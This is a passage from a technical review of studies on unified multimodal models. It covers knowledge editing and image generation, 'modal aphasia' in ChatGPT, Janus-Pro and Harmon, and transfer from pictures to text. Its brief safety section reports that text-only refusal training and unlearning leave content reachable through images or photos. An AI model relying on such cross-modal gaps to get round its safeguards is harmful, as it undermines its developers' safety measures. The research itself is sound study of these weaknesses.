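| Cosine offset at the language model's output | 0.003 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| Relative drift at the language model's output | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.262 |
| Cosine offset at the generator's input, drawing directly | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Cosine offset at the generator's input, reasoning first | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.092 |
| Pictures accepted, drawing directly (%) | 9.7 | 18.5 | 11.4 |
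| Pictures accepted, reasoning first (%) | 28.3 | 19.3 | 16.0 |

The first two rows compare the edited and unedited models on the same neutral prompt. The next two rows compare against the unedited model drawing directly. For these, Gao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the prompt because written reasoning makes it longer.

The first two rows give nearly the same information. When a vector turns without changing length, its drift is √(2 × offset), which would give 0.077, 0.527 and 0.276 for the three models. The edits therefore seem to have turned the hidden states while barely changing their length, and the small drift in Ovis-U1 adds almost no information beyond its small offset.

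BLIP3-o's signal changed most, and it also drew the most new facts directly. But OmniGen2's signal changed more than three times as much as Ovis-U1's, while its image score was less than two points higher.

### Did Ovis-U1's projection remove the edit?

Gao and colleagues attribute much of Ovis-U1's weak signal to the linear projection that reduces 4,096 numbers per token to 1,536 for the generator. With any projection to fewer numbers, some changes to the input leave the output the same. For example, a projection that keeps only the first number of a pair gives 3 for both (3, 4) and (3, 5).

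To find out how much of an edit gets through, they used singular value decomposition, which lists the input directions that a matrix responds to, from strongest to weakest. If Vₖ contains the top k directions and δ is the change an edit makes to the signal, the share of the change that lies along them is

ρ(k) = ‖Vₖᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖².

The projection's 1,536 directions together captured 34.8% of the squared length of the change from PMET edits, 34.2% for AlphaEdit and 31.9% for MEMIT. A change in a random direction would average 37.5% (1536/4096). The strongest 100 directions captured 2.0% of the PMET change, compared with 2.4% for a random one. The edits were therefore no better aligned with the projection than chance. The loss is smaller when measured by length, since a change that keeps 34.8% of its squared length keeps 59% of its length.

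A bigger problem is that the projection weakens an edit relative to the rest of the signal only if it shrinks the edit more. Gao and colleagues don't report how much of an ordinary prompt's signal survives, but their figures suggest that it shrinks about as much as the edit does. Relative drift in Ovis-U1 was 0.078 before the projection and 0.077 at the generator's input. The second figure may come from AlphaEdit instead of PMET, but AlphaEdit's changes were only about 4% smaller before the projection, so a large loss is unlikely even if the editors differ. The projection also can't explain the offset of 0.003, which they measured before the signal reached the projection, so the edit was already weak when it left the language model. It is unclear why the edit was so much weaker at that point in Ovis-U1 than in BLIP3-o.

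The projection is frozen in the sense that editing does not change it. The *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* describes how the developers trained the refiner, the module between the language model and the generator. After a stage that changed the language model, they trained the refiner and the generator for another 275,000 steps to fit the new representations. A knowledge edit also changes the language model, though far less, and the refiner and generator are not retrained afterward.

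Gao and colleagues describe OmniGen2 as passing its hidden states directly to the generator, but Wu and colleagues mention a two-layer transformer refiner that aligns the hidden states before they reach the main generator blocks. The drift measurements cover only the stages before this refiner, so they don't show how it affects an edit.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether Ovis-U1's generator suppresses the edit. Halfway through the diffusion process, they ran it on the same noisy image with the original and the edited conditioning signals, and tracked the difference between the two runs from block to block. The difference stayed within about 2% of its starting size in all five blocks they list, so the generator is unlikely to weaken the edit gradually, at least at this step. This doesn't show that the generator uses the difference, because a change can pass through every block at full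 size and still be unrelated to color.

### Writing the fact before drawing

Gao and colleagues then had the edited models reason in text before drawing, the approach that helped BAGEL draw the favorite fruits of fictional people. They prompted the model with a template for each category of edit, telling it to recall the relevant fact, apply it to the subject and describe how it would look in the scene. The generator then receives this text along with the original image prompt. The model is not given the new fact at this stage, so it has to recall the fact from its edited weights. After one edit changed a peacock's plumage from "iridescent eyed" to "floral", Ovis-U1 wrote about flowers, leaves and vines instead of the feather structure, and then drew a peacock with floral motifs.

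The table gives overall percentages. "Fact written out" means that the new answer appeared somewhere in the model's reasoning.

| Model and editor | Text edit succeeded | Fact written out | Image, direct | Image, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, MEMIT | 59.8 | 43.6 | 8.7 | 24.4 |
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 28.3 |
| Ovis-U1, AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 44.5 | 7.4 | 20.7 |
| BLIP3-o, MEMIT | 68.9 | 45.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
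| BLIP3-o, PMET | 76.3 | 53.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| BLIP3-o, AlphaEdit (softened) | 77.9 | 61.7 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| OmniGen2, MEMIT | 58.3 | 44.6 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| OmniGen2, PMET | 76.2 | 52.0 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit (softened) | 76.4 | 58.9 | 11.5 | 17.9 |

Every combination improved, but by very different amounts. With PMET, Ovis-U1 rose from 9.71% to 28.32%, while BLIP3-o rose only from 18.51% to 19.29%. BLIP3-o's gain came entirely from attributes, as its score on relations fell from 21.0% to 20.8%.

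Even for Ovis-U1, the success rate fell sharply between the text edit and the picture. The text edit succeeded in 72% of cases, the model wrote out the new fact in 54%, and the judge accepted 28% of the pictures. The drop from 72% to 54% probably comes from edits that depend on the original wording and from the stricter test of the written answer. The drop from 54% to 28% has more possible causes. The generator may apply "blue" to the wrong object, draw the apple red as it usually does, or produce a picture that isn't clear enough for the judge.

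With PMET, all three models wrote out the new fact about equally often, in 52% to 54% of cases, so the large differences in their image scores must arise after the text is written. Gao and colleagues suggest that BLIP3-o gains little because its 64 query tokens have to compress the whole text, while Ovis-U1 passes on every token. But OmniGen2 also passes on every text token, and with PMET its image score was lower than BLIP3-o's. BLIP3-o could also lose details that survive the queries between its two diffusion stages. Chen and colleagues describe the first stage as producing image features from the queries and the second as turning those features into pixels.

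### How good is the explanation?

When the generator is separate, an edit can affect the picture only through the conditioning signal. But Gao and colleagues' evidence that a weak signal explains the failures is limited to 100 cases, one editing method for the main measurements, and three models that differ in much more than how they pass text to the generator.

Drift alone doesn't easily explain the results for BLIP3-o, whose edits produced by far the largest drift, yet more than four fifths of its pictures failed. OmniGen2 raises a similar doubt. In a separate measurement, its relative drift was 0.435, apparently with AlphaEdit, and 0.262 with PMET, but its direct image score was practically the same with both editors. Gao and colleagues respond that the change must also be aligned with what the generator uses. That is plausible, but they don't measure alignment for either model. They could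 compare the edited signal for "a studio photo of an apple" with the unedited model's signal for "a studio photo of a blue apple". If the edit moves the first signal toward the second, the change is at least in the right direction.

The larger distances when the model reasons first are even harder to interpret, because any added text changes the signal. An unedited model that wrote a paragraph about red apples would probably produce a large distance too. Comparing the edited model's reasoning with the unedited model's would separate the effect of the new fact from that of a longer prompt.

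It would also help to check, within a single model, whether the edits that reached the picture had changed the signal more than those that didn't. Intervening would be even better, for example by tripling the change and checking whether the apple turns blue.

The text-encoder edits by Arad and colleagues, which did change pictures, provide more direct support. They edited a feed-forward layer much as ROME and MEMIT do, but to change the encoder's final representation of the prompt instead of the next word. To update the Prince of Wales, they looked for a value that moved the representation of "The Prince of Wales" toward that of "Prince William" and away from those of "Prince Charles" and unrelated prompts. They report that the usual way of choosing the value, developed for text-only models, did not work well here.

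On a set of edits to roles and appearances, 93.4% of the images generated for the edited prompt showed the new fact, close to the 98.1% for an unedited model given the fact in its prompt. After 90 edits in a row, the results were almost as good as for single edits. The comparison with unified models is loose, since this encoder doesn't answer questions and the edit only had to work for images. Another limitation is that the judge was a CLIP model, the same type as the encoder. Still, an editor for unified models could try to change both text and images by searching for a hidden state that produces "blue" in text and also moves the image prompt's signal toward that of a blue apple.

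### Does reasoning first count as transfer?

Niu et al. and Gao et al. both describe reasoning before generating an image as a way to transfer knowledge to image generation. The example supports this description. The engineer edited only text and the user's prompt doesn't mention blue, yet the model draws a blue apple. No other model was involved, and the new fact came from the model's own weights.

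The objection is that the generator has only followed a written instruction. Niu and colleagues say that reasoning turns their hard puzzles into "a straightforward text-to-image task". An edited text-only model could write "a blue apple" and send it to an unrelated image generator, with the same result. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reports a very similar case, in which Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro drew none of the test answers correctly from the original prompts, but 91.7% after a rewriter expanded the prompts, often adding the answer. The paper found that a correct answer appeared in the picture only if it had first appeared as text.

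SenseNova, a unified model in the same test, drew 99% of the items correctly when its written reasoning contained the answer and 10% when it didn't. The 10% figure probably rests on few items, because the overall score of 96% implies that the reasoning lacked the answer for only about 3% of them.

*RealUnify* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a test in which models handle understanding and generation as separate steps. BAGEL scored 15 points higher this way, which the paper takes as a sign that models don't build their understanding into generation on their own. *Beyond Structural Unification* (2026) argues more generally that current models keep text and images consistent only in their outputs and have no lasting internal state that underlies both.

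In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the shared context contributes. They gave eight unified models prompts that require reasoning, such as working out how many objects remain after a series of events. BAGEL drew 6.6% correctly from the prompt alone and 17.8% with its reasoning in the context. It reached 62.6% when the context held only the final image description it had written, without the original prompt or the intermediate thoughts. All eight models did best in this last condition.

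If the models were using their reasoning through a deeper internal connection, removing most of that reasoning should have hurt performance. Repeating BAGEL's final description eight times lowered its score by only 6 points, so length doesn't explain the result. During image generation, BAGEL's attention to the intermediate thoughts was more than half its attention to the final description, so the extra text may have interfered. One benefit of unification was that BAGEL wrote better descriptions for its own generator than Qwen2.5-7B, the language model it is built on.

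These were reasoning puzzles, not edited facts. Their prompts also mention objects or states that the picture should leave out, which makes distraction more likely than with UniKE's neutral prompts. But the same test would be easy to run after an edit. Gao and colleagues give the generator both the image prompt and the reasoning, so some of the failures, especially BLIP3-o's, might disappear if the generator received only a short final description.

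For a company that always runs its model with reasoning on, the 28% success rate matters much more than the name. But if the question is whether the two abilities share a fact, the objection is right and the direct score is the one to use, because two unrelated models run in sequence could pass the reasoning-first test. Reasoning first also doesn't change what the edited model draws when reasoning is switched off. Asked for an apple, it is as likely as before to draw a red one.

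The *FoLA* method (2026) falls between the two routes. The understanding side produces hidden tokens, not words, from the prompt, and the generator uses these tokens at every diffusion step. Testing it on a model with an edited fact would show whether the fact can reach the picture without a person or model stating it in words.

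## Models that can draw what they cannot describe: modal aphasia

The editing experiments tested whether changing a model's text answers also changed its pictures. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the pictures and tests whether a model can describe what it has learned to draw, first with ChatGPT and then with two open models that the researchers trained themselves. The paper says a model has modal aphasia if it can accurately draw something from memory but can't accurately describe it from memory. (In people, aphasia is the inability to produce or understand language.) In both tests the model gets only a name or a title, so it can't look at a picture while describing it.

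### Nine movie posters

Movie posters suit this test because a model probably sees many copies of a famous poster in training but few detailed descriptions of it. In August 2025, Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known posters, including those for *The Matrix*, *Inception* and *Back to the Future*. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters accurately, without mentioning anything that isn't there.

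ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* almost perfectly but described it incorrectly. The description had Harry holding a lit wand instead of the Sword of Gryffindor and included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the poster. Someone who knew the story but had never seen the poster might guess these characters.

Aerni and colleagues graded pictures and descriptions against the same list of requirements. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, first compared each output with the real poster and noted every detail it considered relevant. It then merged its notes into one list, with entries such as Harry holding the sword, and graded both outputs against it. If it had found an invented detail in the first comparison, such as Malfoy, it added the absence of that detail to the list. The researchers repeated the procedure three times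 for each poster and corrected the results by hand.

On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the pictures about 6%. The table adds up the marks for all nine posters in one of the three runs.

| | Descriptions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 137 |
| Detail left out | 19 | 3 |
| Detail wrong | 24 | 3 |
| Content invented | 20 | 0 |
| Total requirements | 143 | 143 |

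Aerni and colleagues emphasize that the descriptions contained about 95% of the listed inventions and the pictures contained none. The 95% means little, because the grader compiled that part of the list from inventions it had found in these same outputs, so whichever modality invented details was bound to contain nearly all of them. The more informative result is that no picture added a character or an object.

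The gap remains without the 21 requirements about invented content. The descriptions in this run still failed 35% of the remaining requirements, and the pictures failed 5%. A description can also leave something out without being wrong, whereas a picture has to fill the whole frame. Excluding omissions as well leaves 24 wrong details in the descriptions and three in the pictures.

The comparison also gave the pictures a slight advantage because, when ChatGPT produced more than one, Aerni and colleagues kept the more accurate version. They report that the versions usually differed only in things like sharpness.

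### One product with unknown internals

Aerni and colleagues used only nine posters, chosen for being detailed and well memorized, so the 6% doesn't show how well ChatGPT draws posters in general. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, but none of these could reproduce any of the posters. Leaving them out was reasonable, since a model that can't draw a poster can't show this kind of gap. But the abstract's statement about "leading frontier models" is therefore based on a single product.

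The bigger problem is that outsiders don't know how that product works. If ChatGPT passes image requests to a separate generator, the posters may be stored only in the generator's weights. The language model might then pass on little more than the film's title, and it couldn't describe a poster it had never stored. Aerni and colleagues themselves say modal aphasia would not be surprising in a system assembled from separately trained parts.

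They argue that ChatGPT-5 doesn't call a separate image generator, because it can edit an image accurately over several messages, which they think requires a shared representation of text and images. Even if it does call one, they expect it to pass along a representation that could be turned into either words or pictures. They may be right, but the image being edited is already in the conversation, so accurate editing doesn't show where the model stores a poster it saw in training.

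The ChatGPT version in the study is more than a year old, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the poster test on a newer product. The closest later evidence comes from *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, where three other models also drew new facts much more often than they could state them.

Aerni and colleagues repeated the test in September 2025 with a prompt that told ChatGPT-5 to visualize each poster before describing it. The descriptions still contained far more errors than the pictures, and only the descriptions contained invented details. This test is not closely comparable to the experiments in which a model wrote out a fact before drawing. In those experiments, the generator could use the written text, whereas ChatGPT-5 could not generate an image as part of its reasoning, so the prompt gave it no new image to work from. A fairer test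 would let the model draw the poster first and then describe its own drawing.

### Invented people and invented words

To avoid the uncertainty about ChatGPT, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion), on pictures that no model had seen before. Janus-Pro predicts image codes one after another, while Harmon starts with a masked image and fills it in over several rounds. Both use a language model as the backbone, with other components that translate between images and the backbone's internal representations.

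The first dataset consisted of 600 synthetic portraits, one for each combination of eye color (four options), hair color (six), hairstyle (five) and accessories (five). Each person had a random, made-up name, such as Halsey Welson. A model therefore could not infer a person's eye color from their hair color or name. Aerni and colleagues trained the models to draw each portrait from the name alone, then asked them multiple-choice questions in text, such as which eye color a named person has.

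The second dataset had 840 simple images, one for each combination of seven shapes, four positions, six background colors and five background patterns. Each of these 22 properties had an invented ten-letter name. For example, "leamasifer" meant triangle. Each prompt contained four invented words, and the models had to draw the image they described. The researchers trained the models on 672 of the combinations and held out the other 168. Afterward they asked the models in text what each word meant, offering all the shapes, positions, colors or patterns as options.

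| | Faces | Abstract images |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | About three times as accurate as the text answers | High, including on unseen combinations; about 97% for positions in Janus-Pro |
| Text answers | Barely above guessing | Low, and sometimes no better than guessing |
| Guessing rate in text | About 20% | 14% for shapes, 17% for colors, 20% for patterns, 25% for positions |

The results for faces imply that the models drew somewhat more than 60% of the attributes correctly. Accuracy varied by attribute: Janus-Pro, for instance, got hair color right more often than eye color, probably because eyes take up so little of a portrait. But the attributes that a model drew best were not the ones it described best. If the text answers had used the same knowledge as the drawings, only less reliably, the attributes drawn more accurately should also have been described more accurately.

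The most striking contrast is in how Janus-Pro handled position. It put the shape in the right corner in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked in text which corner a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It was best at explaining the words for shapes, getting about 23% right where guessing would get 14%, although shapes were among the things it drew less well.

The scores for individual properties are imprecise because each is based on few answers. Aerni and colleagues asked about each word once in each of three training runs, so the four words for positions produced only 12 answers. A model that guessed at random would get two or fewer right about 39% of the time, so the below-chance score for positions could easily be luck. The 23% for shapes probably means five right answers out of 21, where guessing would give three. Twelve answers are still enough to show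 that Janus-Pro could not explain the words for positions nearly as well as it could use them.

The text scores for faces are much more reliable, since 600 people with four attributes each make 2,400 questions per run.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The held-out combinations test whether the model has learned the individual words or only memorized whole images. A model could in principle learn to draw 672 abstract images by storing each one with its prompt. It would then have no separate representation of what "leamasifer" means, so there would be no reason to expect it to explain the word. Memorization can't produce the held-out images, because the model has never seen them. To draw them, it has to have learned what each word contributes and combine the four contributions.

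A model that copied the closest picture from its training would score about 75% on average, because that picture would share three of the four properties. If Janus-Pro's 97% for positions also holds for the unseen combinations, it is well above what such copying could achieve. So the model can use "leamasifer" correctly to draw triangles in new settings and still fail to pick "triangle" from a list of seven shapes.

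The study has no equivalent test for the faces. Nothing about the name Halsey Welson determines what the person looks like, so the model can only memorize the portrait. The face experiment resembles the posters more closely, but the failure could mean that the model had stored a picture without breaking it down into hair, eyes and accessories.

Aerni and colleagues trained only the language backbone and froze everything else, including the component that turns image codes into pixels. The image components therefore cannot have learned the pictures in the backbone's place. Before training, "leamasifer" meant nothing to the model, so whatever now links the word to triangles must be in the backbone's weights, which the model also uses to answer text questions. This makes the result more informative than one from ChatGPT, or from a design such as Qwen-Image, where a separate generator can store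 facts about pictures.

New knowledge stored in shared weights may still be in a form that only one task can use. Janus-Pro predicts image codes and words with separate heads. Training may have taught the backbone to respond to "leamasifer" with hidden states that the image head turns into a triangle but the text head can't turn into the word "triangle". Alternatively, the backbone could apply the association only when generating an image. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

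Aerni and colleagues tried not to make the text test too hard. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model only had to match a name to an option, which is easier than writing a description. If an answer was so garbled that a model judge couldn't tell which option it meant, they discarded it instead of counting it as wrong.

Training damage is also an unlikely explanation. On a short test of general knowledge, Janus-Pro scored 44.9% before training, 46.7% after learning the faces and 44.5% after learning the abstract images.

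Harmon is weaker evidence because it answers text questions poorly in general. To check how much this mattered, Aerni and colleagues replaced the person's name with a description of the portrait, giving the attributes in German so that the model couldn't just match words. Harmon's answers were then mediocre but clearly better than guessing, which they were not when it had only the name. Its general weakness on text questions therefore explains only part of the gap.

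### Is it a fundamental property?

The abstract of *Modal Aphasia* describes the phenomenon as "a fundamental property of current unified multimodal models" and not just an artifact of training. Some evidence supports this. The gap appeared in two models that generate images in different ways, even though all the new knowledge was in weights used for both drawing and describing. It also affected concepts that the models could recombine, not just memorized pictures.

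The two models differed in architecture, but their training was one-sided in the same way. In every run, the new name was in the prompt and the right answer was a picture, so neither model was trained to say that a leamasifer is a triangle. On this narrower reading, that is why the models can't describe what they draw. A text edit has the same problem in reverse, because it doesn't train the model to draw the new fact.

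Aerni and colleagues partly accept this. They compare modal aphasia to the reversal curse and suggest a similar cause, namely that training data tend to contain one form of a fact and not the other. For example, a website is more likely to show a film's title with its poster than with a written description of the poster. The two failures still differ, because the drawing test and the text test both start from the name, so the model doesn't have to reverse an association. In that respect the experiment is cleaner than the object swaps in GapEval.

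Other experiments also suggest that the form of the training matters. Wen and colleagues trained vision-language models on portraits of invented people, and the models could then name most of those people from written descriptions. Their training did require them to produce text, though only a name. The comparison with Janus-Pro and Harmon is loose because Wen's models took the portraits as input and never learned to draw them, but far more of their knowledge carried over to text.

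The gap can also favor text, as with BAGEL, which did much better on GapEval's world-knowledge questions in text than in pictures. A lack of written descriptions in the training data may explain why ChatGPT draws movie posters better than it describes them. People have little reason to write down who stands where on a poster, but they have written many articles about paintings such as *American Gothic*. One could test this by asking ChatGPT to draw and describe famous paintings that are as detailed as the posters. If the explanation is right, the gap should be much smaller for the paintings.

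Later studies give each reading some support. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* found that adding text questions about some of the new subjects helped models answer questions about others, but only partly. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found little transfer from generation to understanding even when the separation began in pretraining, so late fine-tuning can't be the only cause. But *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) reports that both tasks can use a new concept if it enters their shared computation early enough.

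The results from Janus-Pro and Harmon are good evidence that the gap is "fundamental" in the sense that it appears by default when a current model learns something from pictures alone. The experiments didn't test the stronger claim that no change in training could close the gap while the design stays the same. A direct test would be to train Janus-Pro on all 600 portraits, add written descriptions of 300 of the people, and ask it about the other 300. Good answers about the other 300 would show that a model with this design can describe what it learned only from pictures, once it has practiced describing other people it learned to draw.

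### What training in text alone leaves behind

The separation also matters for safety. Aerni and colleagues found that a model trained in text to refuse a subject could still draw it. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared 15 unified models and found that nearly all were less safe when producing images than when producing text, though this may reflect less safety training for images.

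Unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) has a similar problem, even in models that can't draw. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to forget facts about 250 real people, places, films and other subjects. The training passages either named the subject or showed a photograph in place of the name. The researchers then asked the models about the facts in both forms, with the name and with the photograph.

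The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with the method that removed the most knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers, so lower is better for the facts to forget and higher is better for the facts to keep.

| | To forget, asked by name | To forget, asked with a photo | To keep, asked by name | To keep, asked with a photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
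| After unlearning from text | 49.8 | 71.0 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| After unlearning from photos and text | 62.9 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

After the model was trained on text alone to forget certain facts, it still answered 71.0% of photo questions about them correctly, down from 82.6%. Even that drop may not be real forgetting, because accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep also fell by about 12 points. The training seems to have made the model slightly worse at photo questions in general. Training with photographs carried over better. On questions that used names, it lowered accuracy by 22 points on the facts to forget and by about 12 on the others.

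This is the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found when they updated facts, where text training carried over to image questions better than the reverse. But updating a fact and forgetting one make different demands. A model can state a new fact if any one route leads to it, such as recognizing the person in a photograph and recalling the fact from the name, but to forget an old fact it has to lose every route. A developer who trains and tests only with names won't notice that the model can still recall the fact from a photograph.

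## Facts supplied only in pictures and asked for in words

Janus-Pro and Harmon learned invented people and words from pictures, but could hardly answer questions about them. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (October 2026), Li, Hong and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on three other models. They then looked for extra training that would help the models state the pictured facts in words. They call their method Knowledge Transfer Probing.

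One of their invented facts is that Arvenbrock's jersey has the number 10. Each training prompt asks for a picture of the jersey in some setting, and each training picture shows a 10 on it. No sentence in the training data gives the number. After training, the researchers ask the model in text, without an image, what number is on Arvenbrock's jersey.

### How the facts were made

The seven categories are the color of a font, the number of items in a collection, the shape of a badge, the larger of two countries on a map, the arrangement of stripes on a flag, the number on a jersey and the title of a book. A language model generated 50 fictional facts for each. An image generator made a picture for each fact, then about 25 edited versions with different scenes or viewpoints. A model removed faulty pictures, leaving 8,552. Another model captioned the pictures, and these captions served as training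 prompts. A language model checked captions and names for anything that might reveal the answer.

Li, Hong and colleagues trained BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and the in-house model GLM-Omni. They updated the weights for both understanding and generation, and mixed in 10,000 unrelated text questions so that an unfamiliar answer format would not hurt the models' performance.

A text answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. A vision-language model grades the pictures. A picture of a jersey must show the right number and the player's name, but the name may be off by one or two letters, or three if it is long.

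### Text answers near the guessing rate

The table gives percentages of correct answers and pictures after this training, with 50 facts per category.

| Fact | Guessing in text | BAGEL, text | BAGEL, picture | GLM-Omni, text | GLM-Omni, picture | SenseNova-U1, text | SenseNova-U1, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font color | 16.7 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 70 | 20 | 32 |
| Number of items | 25 | 14 | 42 | 24 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
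| Badge shape | 20 | 10 | 58 | 20 | 88 | 20 | 98 |
| Larger country | 50 | 24 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 68 | 98 |
| Flag stripes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Jersey number | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 72 | 0 | 88 |
| Book title | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 78 |
| Average | 15.96 | 8.86 | 31.43 | 14.57 | 54.00 | 20.00 | 61.14 |

SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 jerseys with the right number but could not give any of those numbers in text. Some of the other scores are zero because the model never learned the fact. For example, BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 never drew a flag correctly, so their text scores for flags don't measure transfer.

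Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that some of the knowledge transferred directly from pictures to text. But of the 350 text questions, GLM-Omni got 51 right, BAGEL 31 and SenseNova-U1 70, while guessing would get about 56. Most of SenseNova-U1's advantage over guessing comes from the country question, where it got 34 of 50 right and guessing would get 25. In the other six categories together it got 36 right, against about 31 from guessing, a difference that could easily be chance.

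For 34 out of 50, the usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p from n answers, gives 6.6 percentage points. The resulting 95% interval is about 55% to 81%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small tests, and they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also ranks Wilson intervals among the best for small yes-or-no tests. The Wilson interval for 34 out of 50 runs from 54% to 79%, so it still excludes 50%. For the jersey numbers, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero because no answer was right, but the Wilson interval for the true success rate extends up to 7%.

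The country result is less impressive because it is one of 12 text scores in the table from categories where guessing can succeed. Coin flips would give 34 or more correct answers out of 50 about once in 130 tries, but the chance of at least one such result among 12 scores is roughly 9%. So this is suggestive evidence of direct transfer in one model and one category, and no evidence of it in the other two models.

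The country question also shows that a model can score below the guessing rate. BAGEL got only 12 of 50 right, and random guessing between the two countries would do that badly about once in 6,500 tries. BAGEL must often have given some other answer. The guessing rate applies only to a model that picks from the possible answers, and BAGEL apparently had not learned what those were, despite the 10,000 practice questions.

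### Where the jersey number could be stored

*SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a model that, like BAGEL, has separate weights for generating images, but it works directly on pixels, without a pretrained image encoder. Neither model uses its generation weights for a text-only answer.

If training only changes the generation weights to respond to "Arvenbrock" with a 10, the text answer does not change. The text answer can improve only if training changes how the understanding weights process the name.

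Separate weights don't explain the results, though. SenseNova-U1 has them and got the best text score. GLM-Omni represents pictures as discrete codes and trains on words and codes with one common objective, which should make it easier for facts to carry over into text, but its answers were no better than guesses. The models also differ in their original training and in how long the researchers trained them (4,000 steps for BAGEL and 1,500 for the others), so three models are too few to show which design helps.

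### Teaching the answers for half the names

Perhaps the models had stored the facts and only lacked training in stating what they had learned to draw. To test this, Li, Hong and colleagues split each category into two halves of 25 facts. They trained the models on pictures for all the facts, but trained them to answer questions about only the first half. They then tested the models on the second half in text. If Arvenbrock is in the second half, the model is trained to state other players' numbers, but Arvenbrock's number never appears in its training text.

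They tried two kinds of extra training. Textual alignment adds ten text questions for each fact in the first half, with answers that include a little reasoning. Interleaved alignment adds examples in which the model, in one response, draws the jersey, describes the picture and reads off the number. The interleaved runs apparently also kept the text questions, so they had more alignment data.

Allen-Zhu and Li had used the same split with text-only models in a companion to their study of invented biographies. A model trained on everyone's biography together with questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. So training on questions about some people can teach a model to retrieve facts about others, at least when the facts are supplied in text.

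The table shows the results for the second half of the facts, in percent. Each category has 25 facts, so one answer changes a category's score by four percentage points. In the "drawing first" rows, the interleaved models generate a picture before they answer.

| Model and training | Font color | Number of items | Badge shape | Larger country | Flag stripes | Jersey number | Book title | Average |
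|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| BAGEL, textual | 4 | 28 | 24 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 |
| BAGEL, interleaved | 12 | 32 | 20 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| BAGEL, drawing first | 16 | 20 | 56 | 48 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni, textual | 16 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| GLM-Omni, interleaved | 24 | 20 | 64 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 26.9 |
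| GLM-Omni, drawing first | 24 | 48 | 68 | 48 | 64 | 36 | 0 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1, textual | 8 | 20 | 68 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.0 |
| SenseNova-U1, interleaved | 4 | 16 | 84 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.6 |
| SenseNova-U1, drawing first | 8 | 20 | 92 | 96 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 34.9 |

Li, Hong and colleagues emphasize that interleaved alignment beat textual alignment in all three models. It gave 25 more correct answers out of 175 for GLM-Omni, three more for BAGEL and one more for SenseNova-U1. Only the GLM-Omni difference is large enough to be meaningful. They report no repeated runs, so it is also unclear how much the scores would vary if they trained the same model again.

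After either kind of training, the models got no jersey numbers or book titles right in text for facts they had seen only in pictures. They had learned to answer such questions, since they gave 72% of the numbers and 76% to 96% of the titles correctly for the facts they had practiced.

One possible reason is that 25 jerseys cover at most a quarter of the numbers from 0 to 99. If none of the practice jerseys has a 10, the model never learns to connect a drawn 10 on a jersey with the answer "10". Badges have only five possible shapes, so the practice questions probably cover every answer several times. To answer a question about a new badge, the model only has to sort the stored information into one of five familiar classes. More practice might also help with numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on questions about 50,000 people, compared with 25 jerseys here.

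### Recall or better guessing?

A higher score on the second half may not mean that the model has gained access to stored facts, because the practice questions also teach it what an answer looks like and which answers are common. A model that has learned from 25 badges that the answer is always a circle, star, pentagon, square or triangle will get about a fifth of the others right by guessing.

This is enough to explain BAGEL's improvement. Its average rose from 8.9% to 15.4% with textual alignment and 17.1% with interleaved alignment, which is from well below the guessing rate to roughly the guessing rate. On the country question, it went from 24% to 52% and 56%, as one would expect from a model that has learned to name one of the two countries and picks at random. (The 8.9% covers all 50 facts per category and the later figures cover 25, so the comparison is slightly uneven anyway.)

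Guessing can't explain the badge results in the other two models. SenseNova-U1 got 17 of 25 shapes right after textual alignment, and random guessing would do that well less than once in a million tries. Always giving the most common shape wouldn't help much, because the researchers kept the shapes roughly balanced. GLM-Omni got 10 of 25 flags right, which is perhaps even better evidence, because a flag has too many possible arrangements for guessing to work.

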